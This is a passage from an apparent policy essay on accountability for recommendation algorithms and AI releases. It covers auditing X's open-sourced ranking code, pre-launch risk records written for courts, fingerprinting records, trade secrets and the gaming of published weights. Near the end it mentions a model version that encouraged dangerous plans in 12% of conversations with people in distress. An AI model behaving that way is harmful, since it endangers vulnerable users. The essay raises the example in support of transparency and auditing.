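Outsiders also need a way to check that the published formula is the one in use. Elon Musk, X's owner, promised in July 2026 that third parties would be able to compare the running system with the public code, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). An auditor could check a confidential record against the running system by recalculating the scores of a few thousand posts.

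### Writing for a future court

A company that expects a judge to read its record may be too afraid of creating evidence to write anything. If it does write one, the record will most likely be accurate but useless. It could list forty conceivable harms, call each one "possible", and state that the company takes safety seriously. If one of the harms occurred, the company could cite the record to show that it had considered the matter carefully, and also to dispute a claim that it knew, since the record described the other thirty-nine in the same way.

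Risk is harder to understate when the record gives it as a number, because the number can be checked against outcomes. If a company estimates a 5% chance of serious harm for each of 200 releases, about ten should cause serious harm. If thirty do, its estimates were too low, and a court has reason to distrust the next one. A record of accurate estimates can also protect an honest company from jurors' hindsight. A company could still understate risks for years before it had enough releases for anyone to notice.

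Requiring the record before launch also helps, because nobody yet knows which sentence will matter. The company could give an outside body a digital fingerprint of the file, which would reveal any later change without disclosing the contents. Attaching objections in the objector's own words would prevent a lawyer from softening them, though some employees would be less willing to object if they expected a plaintiff's lawyer to quote them.

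### Trade secrets and gaming

Companies have two fair reasons for not publishing everything, the first of which is competition. The AI Act deals with this by requiring regulators to keep the documentation confidential and protect trade secrets. Competition is a weaker reason for withholding weights than for withholding most other technical details. A rival that copied X's weights would still lack the logs of user behaviour that X trains on, which X replaced with artificial data when it released its training code.

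The second reason is that people may game published weights. Someone who reads that a copied link has a weight of 20 may organize people to copy links. But secrecy offers limited protection, since the Polish party and BuzzFeed worked out what Facebook rewarded without seeing the formula. Good design may protect a system better. According to Antipov, X counts a negative reaction for ranking only if the post appeared in that person's home feed, so a group that shares a link in a chat and reports the post together should have little effect, even if X published the rule.

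The seven entries could also have different readers. The public could see the objective in words, the weights wherever the risk of gaming is small, and the measured effects by group. Regulators and auditors could see the whole record as soon as the company signs it, and an injured user could obtain it in a lawsuit under a court order that keeps it confidential. According to Pensler's *Auf GitHub*, Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, said the company published its code so that people could audit and criticize it. To do that, they would also need X's reasons and test results. People in distress and their families would have good reason to want to know that version B encouraged dangerous plans in 12% of conversations with people in distress, and a competitor could do very little with that fact.
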